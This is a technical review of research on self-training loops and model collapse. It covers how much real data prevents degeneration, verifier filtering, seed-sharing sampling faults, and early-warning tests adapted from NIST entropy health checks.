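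For a coding model with 7 billion parameters, average accuracy rose from 56.6% to 61.6% on coding benchmarks and from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics benchmarks, which the training had not covered. The average of the two rose from 40.2% to 50.4%, against 48.6% for a comparable model trained on 57,000 curated mathematics problems.

Hardly any of this improvement can have come from new outside information. The results depend only on the programs and the Python interpreter, which the loop already holds. The researchers ran each program twice and discarded it if the outputs differed, which removed programs that returned random values. An overseer who tracked only outside information would have measured almost none while the model improved. Larger models gained more (5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 13.2 at 14 billion), perhaps because they had learned more during pretraining.

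### Filtering synthetic data with a verifier

A verifier can also pass on information that the generator lacks. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator on only 500 real pictures of handwritten digits. They trained a separate verifier to tell real pictures from synthetic ones, using up to 60,000 real pictures. In each round, the generator produced new digits, the verifier selected the most realistic 10% for each digit, and the generator trained on those.

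The researchers measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares generated images with real ones and is lower for better images. After 40 rounds with the strongest verifier, the best generator scored 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained directly on all 60,000 real images. Quality became much worse without the verifier, and progress stopped early or reversed with weaker ones.

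A choice that keeps 10% of candidates carries at most h(0.1), or 0.47 bits per candidate. Over many candidates, these fractions of a bit gave the generator a lot of information about pictures it had not been trained on. This counts as outside information if another organisation operates the verifier and holds its training pictures, but not if the developer already stores those pictures as part of the loop.

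Yi and colleagues found a similar pattern in text. They fine-tuned a small language model on an eighth of a news-summary dataset, had it write its own summaries, and kept the eighth that shared the most words with the reference summaries. Over 15 rounds, the model's score rose and then levelled off, while an unfiltered version fluctuated around its starting point. This verifier had the right answers, which a real loop often lacks.

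In the paper's simple statistical model, improvement stops because each round moves the estimate closer to the verifier's value and the influence of the original data fades. If the verifier is slightly wrong, quality may rise at first because filtering removes random errors, then stall or fall as the estimate takes on the verifier's error. In a 60-round simulation with a biased verifier, the estimate ended at the verifier's value, not the true one.

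*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) defines the blind-spot rate as the share of a language model's errors that a verifier accepts. Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 answers wrong and the verifier rejects 15 of those. The other five enter the training data as correct answers, and another round with the same verifier cannot identify them.

A more thorough check can miss fewer errors while still returning a one-bit verdict. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) gives the example of a solution that reaches the correct answer, 45, despite containing the step 9 × 5 = 50. A filter that checks only the final answer accepts this solution, while one that recalculates every step rejects it. Both filters return one bit per solution, so counting bits cannot show which is better.

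### Whether a proof checker's verdict is outside information

Under the strict definition of the loop's boundary, a proof checker's verdict is not outside information, because the axioms and the proof already determine it. But the model's prediction of the verdict is uncertain. If the model assigns a 50% probability to the proof being valid, the verdict has a surprisal of 1 bit.

The verdict, much like AlphaZero's early games, is therefore new to the model but does not come from the outside world. Zenil and colleagues similarly distinguish computation, which reveals more of what the existing evidence implies, from observation, which adds to the evidence.

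One way to classify a source of feedback is by whether the loop already holds everything that determines its result. This is true of a proof checker, but not of an alloy's measured melting point, a person's rating, or a program's measured running time on a real chip. A test suite may provide both kinds of feedback. Running stored tests adds nothing from outside, but a new test written by an engineer adds information about what the engineer expects the program to do.

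*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes training a 7-billion-parameter model to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks them against a formal specification. Each batch has 16 tasks with eight attempts at each, so the verifier returns up to 128 verdicts, which carry at most 128 bits. Those bits add no outside information beyond what is in the specifications, which came from an existing benchmark and entered the loop once.

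The verifier cannot check whether a specification matches what its writer intended. If a specification for a sorting program requires the output to be in order but not to contain the same items as the input, a program that always returns an empty list will pass. Finding that mistake takes someone who knows what the program is for, and their correction would be outside information. An overseer could therefore count computed verdicts separately from measurements and human judgements, since a loop can have millions of computed verdicts and almost none of the other two.

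## How much outside data keeps self-training from degenerating

An overseer can measure how much outside information a loop receives by counting new documents, measurements and human judgements, but still has to judge whether it is enough. The best-studied sign of too little is model collapse, and most research on it is about how much "real" data a loop needs. In that research, "real" data means any data from the original source, including replayed old data, which add no new outside information.

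### Replacing the original data or keeping it

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) brought the problem to wide attention in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter language model, on Wikipedia text in blocks of 64 tokens. The model then wrote a continuation of each block, and the next model trained only on these continuations. Over the generations, perplexity on real test text rose from 20 to 28, an increase of about half a bit per token. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

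Shumailov and colleagues distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses rare cases, from late collapse, in which its output barely resembles the original data and often varies far less. They trace both to three kinds of error that compound over the generations: a finite sample can miss rare cases, a model may be unable to represent the true distribution, and the training method may settle on a poor fit. Larger samples remove only the first kind.

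In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues objected that such experiments discard the old data in each generation, whereas text on the internet accumulates. They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of simple children's stories, and then had each model generate a synthetic collection of the same size. The table shows the test loss of a model with 9 million parameters.

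| Training data | Test loss |
|---|---|
| First model: original stories | 1.82 |
| Fourth model: latest synthetic stories only | 2.39 |
| Fourth model: latest synthetic stories only, but four times as many | 2.18 |
| Fourth model: original stories plus all synthetic ones so far | 1.74 |

With replacement, the loss reached 2.91 by the tenth model. It reached 9.85 when the researchers sampled at a lower temperature, which makes a model choose its most likely tokens more often. Models of up to 126 million parameters showed the same pattern over four generations.

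No new data entered the accumulating loop after the first generation. The original stories made up only a quarter of the fourth model's training data, yet its loss was lower than the first model's. An overseer who tracked only the inflow of outside information would have recorded zero and might have expected the loop to collapse. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories, so what mattered was that they came from outside the loop and stayed in the training data.)

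Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the difference with a linear model that each generation refits to noisy labels from its predecessor. If E is the first model's error, the error after n generations is

n × E with replacement, and (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × E with accumulation.

When data accumulates, generation i contributes only 1/i of the data, so its noise shifts the fit by 1/i as much as it would with replacement and adds 1/i² as much to the squared error. After 100 generations, the error is 100E with replacement but 1.63E with accumulation, where it never exceeds π²/6 × E, or about 1.64E. If each generation instead replaces the data with an ever larger synthetic set, the error after 100 generations is about 5.2E and keeps growing slowly.

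Accumulation only partly protected an image generator that the same researchers trained on photographs of faces. Its test error still rose slowly, and the faces it generated seemed to lose details such as glasses.

### What counts as collapse

Researchers also disagree about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 publications. Some define it as a rise in average error, but they differ on whether any rise counts or whether it must be catastrophic or unbounded. Others define it as a loss of variety or rare cases, invented content, or a change in how fast models improve with more data.

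Whether a model has collapsed can depend on how collapse is defined. In one experiment with accumulating data, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran the experiment counted any increase in error as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues required the error to keep growing, so they concluded from the same graph that accumulation had prevented collapse.

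Two signs of collapse in a single paper can have different causes. Shumailov and colleagues prove that a bell curve repeatedly refitted to its own samples eventually loses all its variance, and that its expected distance from the original grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the distance grows because the curve's mean drifts, which someone measuring only variety would miss.

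Schaeffer and colleagues think that total collapse is unlikely in practice. In the simplest model, each generation draws D samples from the previous one and copies their frequencies. They estimate that the expected number of generations until only one outcome is left is a multiple of D times the original entropy. This estimate seems too high when there are many possible outcomes, because each sample copies one from the previous generation, and all the samples trace back to a single original after about 2D generations on average. But with a quadrillion tokens of public text, even 2D is far more than any realistic number of models.

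They do expect models to lose rare content, though they say it is unclear how much and how quickly. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, a 2026 survey, also reports that performance on rare entities deteriorates early. Much of the newer theory is about how much real data is enough. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) proves that training stays within a bounded distance of a stable state if the ratio of human to synthetic data exceeds a threshold.

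### The grounding fraction over many generations

Two simple models in the current version of the paper by Zenil and colleagues show why a threshold can be sufficient without being necessary. The first describes the average effect of mixing in real data. Let P be a fixed reference distribution, Q_t the model's distribution in generation t, and α_t the grounding fraction, the share of that generation's training signal that comes from P. The next model reproduces the mixture exactly:

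Q_{t+1} = α_t P + (1 − α_t) Q_t.

Subtracting P from both sides gives

Q_{t+1} − P = (1 − α_t)(Q_t − P).

Each generation therefore multiplies the remaining error by 1 − α_t. After t generations, the fraction of the original error that remains is

β_t = (1 − α_0)(1 − α_1) … (1 − α_{t−1}).

Suppose a word makes up 10% of the reference data but only 2% of the first model's output. When β_t has fallen to one half, the word's share is 6%.

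Consider a grounding fraction that shrinks as α_t = 1/(t + 2), so that it runs 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The product is

½ × ⅔ × ¾ × … × t/(t + 1) = 1/(t + 1),

which tends to zero. The model approaches P even though the real share vanishes.

If the fraction shrinks faster, as α_t = 1/(t + 2)², half of the error remains for ever. Each factor has the form 1 − 1/k² = (k − 1)(k + 1)/k², and after cancellation the product is

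β_t = (t + 2)/(2(t + 1)),

which tends to one half.

| Grounding fraction | Error left after 10 generations | After 100 | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 35% | 0.003% | 0 |
| 1/(t + 2) | 9.1% | 1.0% | 0 |
| 1/(t + 2)² | 54.5% | 50.5% | 50% |

As long as no grounding fraction α_t equals 1, the error disappears exactly when the sum of all the α_t is infinite. Zenil and colleagues present this as a correction to the stronger claim that the grounding fraction must stay above some positive minimum. Such a minimum is sufficient but not necessary.

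A single measurement of the grounding fraction is therefore not enough to tell whether a loop is healthy. Under the first shrinking schedule, the fraction is 1% at t = 98, when about 1% of the original error is left. Under the second, it is 1% at t = 8, when 56% of the error is left.

P could be a stored dataset that the developer replays in every generation. The loop would then converge to the frequencies in that dataset, including its mistakes.

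Replay is also a poor defence if the world changes. Under the 1/(t + 2) schedule, even a loop that always receives current data ends up with an equal-weight average of the first model and all the data so far. If a fact changed at generation 50, only about half of the model's probability would be on the new version at generation 100, compared with 99.5% if current data made up a constant 10% of each generation's training data. Zenil and colleagues assume a fixed P, so this example goes beyond their analysis, but it suggests that a vanishing share of real data is safer for stable facts than for changing ones.

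### Sample size and lost diversity

The mixture model has no sampling noise. The second model of Zenil and colleagues has nothing else. Each generation draws N samples from the current distribution and takes their frequencies as the next one. They measure diversity by

V = 1 − Σ q_i²,

where q_i is the probability of outcome i, so V is the chance that two independent draws differ. To find V for the next generation, pick two items from the N samples, with replacement. With probability 1/N they are the same item and cannot differ. Otherwise they are two independent draws from the old distribution, which differ with probability V. On average, then,

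V_next = (1 − 1/N) × V.

With N = 100, each generation loses 1% of the remaining diversity, so about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰) is left after 100 generations. With N = 10,000, 99% is left after the same number of generations.

Samples that grow fast enough can preserve diversity without any real data, so high diversity doesn't prove that the loop is receiving outside information. If the sample sizes are 4, 9, 16 and so on, the losses follow the same product as in the second mixture schedule, and half of the expected diversity survives indefinitely. If the sizes are 2, 3, 4 and so on, diversity tends to zero.

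For a loop with both real data and sampling noise, Zenil and colleagues give two conditions that together are enough for the error to vanish: the grounding fractions α_t sum to infinity, and the expected number of real samples in a generation, N_t × α_t, grows without limit. Both hold if α_t = 1/(t + 2) and N_t = (t + 2)². The real share then falls from 50% at the first update to about 1% at t = 100, while the expected number of real samples rises from 2 to 102.

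A word with a true share of 1% illustrates why the number matters. If each generation draws 10,000 samples from a mixture that is 10% real, the word's share will eventually fluctuate around 1% with a standard deviation of about 0.23 percentage points. If only 1% of the mixture is real, the figure is 0.71 points, and the word may often come close to disappearing. But if the developer also draws 100,000 samples, it drops to 0.22 points. The first and last cases have different real shares but the same 1,000 real samples per generation. (The loop with the smaller share would still take about ten times as long to correct an initial error.)

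These models describe lists of outcomes, whereas a neural network can generalise from its samples or distort them in ways that simple copying does not. Still, they suggest that the grounding fraction is useful only alongside the number of outside samples, the size of the synthetic sample and the data retained from earlier generations, and that an overseer would need to record all of these over the loop's whole history.

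### Drift and selection in published text

Diversity as measured by V says little about rare content. A word that makes up one token in 10,000 could vanish and V would barely change. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, studies such losses in a public body of text that models both learn from and add to. If a word has frequency p and a model generates M tokens independently, the word is missing from that batch with probability

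(1 − p)^M.

The chance that a word with a frequency of one in 10,000 will not appear in a batch is 37% for a batch of 10,000 tokens and about 0.005% for a batch of 100,000.

This process, which Riis calls drift, has no bias against rare words. A word's expected frequency stays the same from one generation to the next, but if a batch happens to omit the word and replaces the whole corpus, the word cannot return. If the new batch replaces only 10% of the corpus, each generation adds a hundredth of the variance that full replacement would add, and a word missing from the batch survives in the other 90%.

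People and ranking systems also select which text gets published. Riis models this with n-gram models, which predict each word from the few before it, and lets some of them look several words ahead before choosing. If everything the models generate is published, the corpus keeps only the patterns that a short-memory model can reproduce, and looking ahead no longer helps. The corpus can keep its deeper structure indefinitely if publication rewards a standard that a short-memory model cannot meet.

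An exact calculation with a five-word vocabulary confirmed both outcomes. Riis measured the deeper structure as the divergence between the corpus and what the short-memory model would produce. This divergence fell almost to zero without the standard and settled above zero with it. The paper gives the value with the standard as 2.57 bits in one place and 0.109 in another. The theoretical maximum is 4.64 bits.

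Riis also ran ten generations of a three-word model on Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction, with 120,000 tokens per generation. Without selection, rare word sequences disappeared and the prose became more generic. When a filter favoured text the model could continue without running out of examples, the model kept more of its three-word patterns but became more repetitive. Riis presents this as an illustration and does not claim that modern language models behave like n-gram models.

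Selection can thus preserve structure in a loop whose grounding fraction is zero, as a verifier can, but what it preserves depends on the selection standard. A site that publishes only finished proofs and working programs leaves out the failed attempts. A later model could learn from that site what a correct proof looks like, but little about how to search for one.

### Experiments that vary the real share

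Several experiments from 2026 test how much real data a language model needs, all with models far smaller than frontier models. Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, fine-tuned a pretrained GPT model with 125 million parameters for 50 generations, using about a million tokens per generation. With no real data, the variety of the model's output fell almost to zero and its perplexity on real text worsened. With 10% real data, the output stayed varied and perplexity kept improving, as it did with 100%.

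The 10% loop received about 105,000 tokens of new real text per generation, or about 5 million in total. The experiment does not show whether reusing the same 105,000 tokens 50 times would have worked as well.

Wang and colleagues also prove a guarantee for loops that retain all their data and keep receiving real data at a constant share α. The distance from the true distribution shrinks at least as fast as

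t^(−min(p, α)),

apart from a logarithmic factor when p = α. Here t is the number of generations and p describes how quickly the learner would improve on real data alone. If p is 0.5, any share above 50% gives the same rate, and halving the guaranteed error takes four times as many generations. At a share of 10%, it takes 1,024 times as many. A small real share may therefore prevent collapse and still make progress extremely slow. The proof does not cover cross-entropy, the loss that language models are trained on, so it supports the experiment only indirectly.

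The same theory shows a weakness in any measure based on quantity. If the real data come from a source with a fixed bias, the loop converges to the biased distribution as fast as it would converge to the true one with unbiased data. A large inflow of outside data would then make the model reproduce that bias more closely.

*From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) describes an experiment in which the real share shrinks. In generation t, a GPT-2 model received 1,000 fresh documents and 200t synthetic ones, a real share of

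α_t = 1000/(1000 + 200t).

The grounding fraction is 83% in the first generation and would be 33% in the tenth. Perplexity fell over the generations, whereas it rose sharply in a loop that added only synthetic documents. This schedule meets the condition that the grounding fractions sum to infinity. It does not meet the second condition of Zenil and colleagues, because the number of fresh documents stays constant, but that condition is not required. A finite experiment cannot establish what would happen in the limit.

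Average performance can stabilise after much of the rare content has gone. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) reports on a small model that writes one character at a time. With no fresh data, its error on human text rose by 1.77 bits per character by generation 6, and its rare-word coverage fell to 4% of its starting value. With 30% fresh data, both measures settled within two generations, but rare-word coverage had fallen to 41% of its starting value. Much of the loss came in the first generation, when the model misspelled most rare words, so an overseer who began measuring at generation 2 would have missed it and seen a stable loop.

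How a developer trains each generation can matter as much as the mix of real and synthetic text. *SIGMA* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2026) compared two loops that used the same mixing rule. One restarted from the original model in each generation, and the other continued from the previous generation's weights. The researchers converted the models' answers to points in 384 dimensions and measured how widely the points were spread. After 50 generations, the logarithm of this measure had fallen by 151 in the first loop and by 1,537 in the second. Averaged over the dimensions, about 67% of the original squared spread remained in the first loop and 2% in the second.

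Gu and colleagues consider the second loop closer to real practice, but Schaeffer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no frontier model trained that way. Continuing from old weights does not always cause collapse. Wang and colleagues trained their model this way, and it remained stable with 10% real data.

Some reports of rapid collapse may also reflect how the software sampled text. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) tested models with 1 to 4 billion parameters and traced the fast loss of varied wording to a random seed that all requests shared and every generation reused. Without that seed, five of eight models drifted only slowly.

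### Setting an acceptable risk

To set a quota of real data, a developer has to decide which losses matter and how much risk of them to accept. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) define failure as a rare category's most typical examples falling below half of their original share. They look for the quota that gives a 20% chance of failure after six rounds.

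Their work with Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing and accessories, shows why they look at typical examples. After six rounds, the share of the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of its reference value. A simple count of bags would not have revealed this loss, because a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags. Random noise that the researchers added to the synthetic images had scattered the typical bags and pushed other items into the "bag" category.

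Finding the right quota by running every possible loop would take tens of thousands of training runs. Zhang and colleagues instead trained models for one generation from different starting mixtures, measured what each produced, and calculated how the probabilities would change over six rounds. They tested the method on ten kinds of generator that learn simple two-dimensional patterns from 128 examples per round. For nine of them, the predicted failure rates were off by 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points on average. For the tenth, whose response to the same data changed over the rounds, the error was 16 points. A quota calculated from one generation may therefore not be safe for a model that changes as the loop runs.

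## Early-warning tests for a running training loop

A developer might want to check the loop continuously, as health tests do for a noise source, as well as set a quota of real data. Nobody seems to have applied the SP 800-90B tests to training data. A non-exhaustive search of preprints found only studies of generators, such as Bin Junaid's signing device, and of the estimators themselves.

*Machine Learning Predictors for Min-Entropy Estimation* (2024) uses GPT-2, an early language model, to estimate the min-entropy of random number generators and compares the results with NIST's. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson, 2023) showed that NIST's older test suite, SP 800-22, can miss a backdoor in a generator that supplies noise to a machine-learning method. *SynthSentry* (2026), a paper on detecting synthetic text, points out that earlier studies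 of collapse give no decision procedure for an unlabelled corpus.

Applying the health tests to a training loop is therefore reasoning by analogy, though several experiments help show how well each test might work.

| Check on a noise source | Possible counterpart in a training loop |
|---|---|
| Restart test: outputs after different restarts must not be related | Compare texts across requests and across generations |
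| Entropy estimates after restarts must not fall below half the initial figure | Raise an alarm if the model's uncertainty on fixed prompts halves |
| Repetition count test: one value must not occur too many times in a row | Look for the same document several times in a row |
| Adaptive proportion test: one value must not fill too much of a window | Look for a website, phrase or model that supplies too much of a batch |

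The analogy has a general weakness because training is meant to change the model. SP 800-90B requires a noise source to be stationary, meaning that its probabilities stay the same over time, so any large change is suspicious. In a training loop, a test that compares the model with its starting point may mistake learning for failure.

### A restart test for text generators

The restart test compares many outputs because each one might look random on its own. In a training loop, the closest equivalent to a restart is a new request to the program that generates text. Liu and Han found that such requests can be related without the developer intending it.

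They used vLLM, a program for running language models. To choose a token, vLLM draws a random number q for every token in the vocabulary from an exponential distribution with mean 1. It then picks the token with the largest p/q, where p is the model's probability for that token. vLLM therefore picks each token with probability exactly p, so the method itself is sound.

A developer can set a seed to make the output repeatable, and the seed then determines every draw. If the developer sends thousands of prompts with one seeded configuration, all the requests share the same draws. A token that gets a small q at step 14 of one text gets the same q at step 14 of every other text. If the developer reuses the seed in the next generation, the draws repeat there too.

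Suppose a token has probability p and its draw is x. Whether it wins also depends on the other tokens' draws, and its chance of winning is

w = exp(−x(1 − p)/p).

If p is 5% and x is 0.051, then w is about 38%. Only about 5% of draws fall below that value of x. Across many unrelated prompts that give the token a 5% probability, the token would appear at that step nearly eight times as often as it should.

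Averaged over all possible draws, however, w is exactly p. Each request is therefore a correct sample from the model, and no test on one request can reveal the fault. (This holds for a fixed model, before it trains on text made with the same draws.)

### Why the same seed must return

To find out what makes the fault harmful, Liu and Han ran small loops under four seed rules. In each generation, a model continued 4,200 Wikipedia paragraph openings of 8 to 16 words each. A filter reduced the results to 2,100 texts, and a fresh copy of the original model trained on them. They measured diversity as the number of distinct four-word phrases in 800 texts divided by the total number. The table shows diversity after three generations for two models, whose scores started between 0.98 and 1.00.

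| Seed rule | Shared by all requests | Reused every generation | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One seed for everything | yes | yes | 0.152 | 0.051 |
| New shared seed each generation | yes | no | 0.955 | 0.981 |
| Own seed for each request, reused | no | yes | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Own seed for each request, always new | no | no | 0.999 | 1.000 |

Diversity collapsed only when all requests shared a seed and every generation reused it. Liu and Han explain this with a simplified model in which training moves a token's probability part of the way from p towards w. Suppose it moves halfway each generation, and the token starts at 5% with a draw of 0.051. Its probability at that step rises to about 21% after one generation, 52% after two and 74% after three, because the same small draw raises it each time. With a new draw in each generation, the expected change would be zero.

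In StableLM-2-1.6B, the phrase "Directory Wedding Simple Instructions" appeared in 2 of the 800 texts before any training and in all 800 after three generations.

Using a new shared seed for each generation slowed this process but did not make the loop safe. In StableLM-3B, one phrase first appeared in generation 4, in about 3% of texts, and reached 15% by generation 8. In Minitron-4B, the share of texts containing the most common phrase rose from 7% to 30% in a single generation.

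All four rules supplied the same outside text, the openings of the Wikipedia paragraphs, but StableLM-3B's final diversity scores ranged from 0.05 to 1.00. A fall in diversity can therefore reveal a defect in the sampling program without measuring how much outside information the loop receives.

### Comparing texts position by position

Comparing texts across requests could have revealed the shared seed before any training. With a shared seed, 6% to 9% of the first texts from five of the models began with the same three words as another text. With a separate seed for each request, at most 0.3% did.

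Liu and Han also looked for tokens that appeared much more often at one step than at others, which resembles NIST's column-by-column check. They counted a case when a token appeared at a step in at least 8 of 800 texts and at least four times as often as usual. Each batch with a shared seed contained 874 to 1,677 such cases, and each batch with separate seeds contained 3 to 23. For example, StableLM-2-1.6B produced the token for "in" at step 14 in 262 of 800 texts, when the token's rate at other steps would suggest about 5.

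The filter in the experiment judged each text separately and missed the fault. It removed texts that were too short or too repetitive, but even in the collapsed loops it always found 2,100 texts to keep.

Changing the seed after training does not fully repair the model, so it is important to find the fault beforehand. When the researchers gave the collapsed StableLM-2-1.6B a separate seed for each request, its diversity score recovered only to 0.82. The phrase that had filled every text still appeared in 46% of the new ones.

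However, the share of texts with the same opening is a poor guide to how much diversity the loop will lose. At a lower sampling temperature (0.7), about 7% of StableLM-2-1.6B's texts still shared an opening, but diversity declined no faster over six generations than with separate seeds. Sending each prompt ten times also produced many shared openings but did no harm within three generations. Across 13 models, those whose first texts shared the most openings tended to keep more diversity later.

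### Incoherent text with a high diversity score

Three of the eight models became incoherent within three generations, even though each request had its own seed. Granite-3.3-2B wrote strings of unrelated words by generation 2 and loops of brackets and punctuation by generation 3. Its diversity score was still 0.996 because the incoherent texts differed from one another. Qwen2.5-1.5B's score rose from 0.933 to 0.992 as its text turned into word lists and switched between languages.

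Liu and Han also measured the perplexity of the texts under a separate model, GPT-2-large. For Granite, it rose from 104 to 669 by generation 2, which would have been a clear warning. In generation 3 it fell to 319, even though the share of texts containing long runs of symbols had risen from 34% to 93%. A developer who looked only at the latest change might have thought the model was recovering.

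The models were small, and most settings had only one run. The experiments show that the fault can cause rapid collapse, but not how many published cases it explains.

### An alarm on falling entropy

*Silent Collapse* (Zhang, 2026) proposes a warning based on the model's uncertainty. The developer measures every generation of the model on an anchor set, which is a fixed set of examples (here, 2,000 prompts). The anchor entropy is the average entropy of the model's predictions on these prompts. It is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens and low when it strongly favours a few.

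Zhang's rule raises an alarm when anchor entropy falls below half its starting value. NIST's restart test also uses a threshold of one half, but Zhang does not cite the NIST standard, and the shared value is not evidence for either threshold.

Zhang tested the rule on a small language model that trained on TinyStories in five separate runs. The model counted as collapsed if its perplexity on validation text rose above five times its lowest value so far and never came back down. Zhang reports that the alarm came before the collapse in all five runs, with a median lead of two generations. The median alarm came in generation 4 and the median collapse in generation 6.

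The quartiles in the paper are hard to reconcile with the alarm coming before the collapse in every run. The upper quartile for the alarm is generation 6, which by the usual calculation means that two of the five runs raised it in generation 6 or later. The upper quartile for the collapse is also generation 6, so at most one run can have collapsed later than that. At least one run should therefore have had no lead. The alarm rule was also somewhat flexible, because when entropy alone was ambiguous, Zhang used whichever signal came first, entropy or the amount of change in the model's internal representations between generations.

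A record of the training mix would have warned the developer at least as early as the entropy alarm. The planned share of real data fell from 75% in generation 1 to 50%, then 25%, and was zero from generation 4 onwards. The median entropy alarm came just as the real data ran out.

### Testing the threshold on GPT-2

Zhang repeated the experiment with GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on Wikipedia text. The starting entropy was 3.48, so the alarm threshold is 1.74. The table compares an unregulated loop with one that included 10% real data.

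| Generation | Unregulated: entropy | Unregulated: perplexity | 10% real: entropy | 10% real: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.48 | 30.9 | 3.48 | 30.9 |
| 1 | 3.07 | 25.7 | 2.15 | 27.8 |
| 2 | 2.64 | 23.0 | 1.69 | 32.9 |
| 3 | 2.12 | 25.2 | 1.71 | 34.0 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 50.1 | 1.79 | 33.8 |
| 7 | 0.87 | 130.0 | 1.98 | 31.9 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 208.0 | 2.21 | 29.7 |

The loop with 10% real data crosses the threshold in generation 2 but never collapses. Its perplexity peaks at 34.0 and ends slightly below where it started, so this is a false alarm. Waiting for a second low reading would not have prevented it, because entropy is still below 1.74 in generation 3.

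In the unregulated loop, the alarm comes in generation 4, three generations before the collapse. By Zhang's definition, the collapse comes in generation 7, when perplexity passes 115, five times its minimum. But perplexity has already more than doubled from its minimum by generation 4, so anyone monitoring it would have noticed the problem without the entropy measure.

Entropy also falls when a model learns. Between generations 0 and 2 of the unregulated loop, entropy drops from 3.48 to 2.64 while perplexity improves from 30.9 to 23.0. Falling entropy indicates a problem only if the model is becoming more confident than its accuracy justifies.

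### Whether the regulator needs the entropy signal

Zhang also built a regulator that reduces the share of synthetic data as entropy falls. It calculates a trust value for each generation,

τ = (H_previous/H_0)²,

and keeps it between 0.2 and 1. If entropy has fallen to 70% of its starting value, τ is 0.49, and the loop uses much less synthetic text than planned.

The regulator prevented collapse on TinyStories in all five runs, but so did every simpler control.

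| Method on TinyStories | Average synthetic share | Final perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unregulated | 89% | about 190 million |
| Entropy regulator | 27% | 11.9 |
| Trust values in shuffled order | 29% | 11.6 |
| Fixed 50% synthetic | 50% | 13.7 |
| Fixed 27% synthetic | 27% | 10.9 |

Shuffling the trust values breaks the link between the entropy reading and the response, yet the loop did just as well. The benefit evidently came from using less synthetic text, and using the entropy signal to time the response added no measurable benefit. Zhang objects that the fixed 27% was chosen with hindsight to match the regulator's average, and expects the regulator to do better when data quality changes over time. It may, but the experiment did not vary data quality, and the fixed 50% also prevented collapse although it was not matched to the regulator's average.

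Zhang also tested how much an early warning helps by trying to repair the models from generations 2, 4, 6 and 8 of one unregulated run. With 0.5% real data and 400 training steps, perplexity after the repair was 64, 57, 92 and 124. With 10% real data and 1,600 steps, it was between 37 and 41 for all four. An alarm in generation 4 would therefore have helped a developer with very little real data, but waiting until generation 8 made almost no difference when the repair used more real data and more training steps.

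### Character entropy can miss repetition

An overseer also has to decide which kind of entropy to measure. In *The Mirror Loop*, DeVilling (2025) repeatedly prompted GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash to improve their own answers. The 144 sequences, each ten iterations long, covered arithmetic, code, explanation and reflection. The models' weights never changed, so this was not training.

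Without outside help, the models changed their answers less and less. The average edit distance between successive versions, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.193 in the first two iterations to 0.087 in iterations 6 and 7. The share of new three-word phrases and the change in meaning, measured by comparing numerical representations of the texts, both fell almost to zero. Accuracy on arithmetic and code stayed the same or declined slightly.

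Character entropy, which depends on how often each letter or symbol occurs, was essentially stable according to the paper's results section, although the abstract lists it among the measures that showed the same decline.

A thousand copies of an article have the same character entropy as one copy, because they contain each letter in the same proportions. This would also be true in a training loop, whatever the differences between revision and training.

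Novelty is more informative here, but it needs a threshold. DeVilling counted a sequence as stalled when the average change over three iterations stayed below 0.05. By that standard, 9 of 24 unaided GPT-4o-mini sequences stalled, but only 4 did with a threshold of 0.02. The paper also proposes an automatic detector that combines novelty with change in meaning, but gives only its expected accuracy, not its measured accuracy. A low score may also be harmless if the model has already found a short correct answer.

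In a second set of sequences, DeVilling added one external check, such as a calculation or a fact, at the third iteration. The change between versions rose from 0.148 before the check to 0.190 after it. So novelty responded to outside information in this experiment, but it also rises when a sampling program simply becomes more random.

Gu and colleagues calculate the observed spread of a model's answers and a more conservative bound on that spread. They treat a sharp fall in the observed spread without a matching fall in the bound as a sign of early collapse.

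### Looking for duplicates

The repetition count test could run on whole documents if the developer gives each one a short digital fingerprint. It would quickly detect a crawler stuck saving the same error page. Copies scattered through a dataset are harder to find.

Liu and Han found many scattered copies in data released with a model-collapse study by Kazdan and colleagues, who had fine-tuned Gemma-2-27B. The study's sampling program sent 64 identical empty prompts at a time with one seeded configuration and asked for 64 texts from each. When Liu and Han ran the same kind of call with a smaller model, it returned 4,096 texts, only 64 of them distinct. One of the released datasets has 12,531 rows but only 907 distinct texts, and 167 of these, each repeated 54 to 60 times, fill three-quarters of the rows.

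Suppose a developer expected all 12,531 rows to be different. Each row would then have a 1/12,531 chance of being drawn, for a min-entropy of 13.6 bits. With a false-alarm probability of 2⁻²⁰, the standard's formulas give a cutoff of 3 identical rows in a row for the repetition count test and 4 occurrences in a window of 512 rows for the adaptive proportion test. If the rows were in random order, the repetition count test would have only about an 18% chance of raising an alarm anywhere in the dataset. The adaptive proportion test would raise an alarm in about three windows out of ten, so it would almost certainly raise at least one across the dataset's 24 windows.

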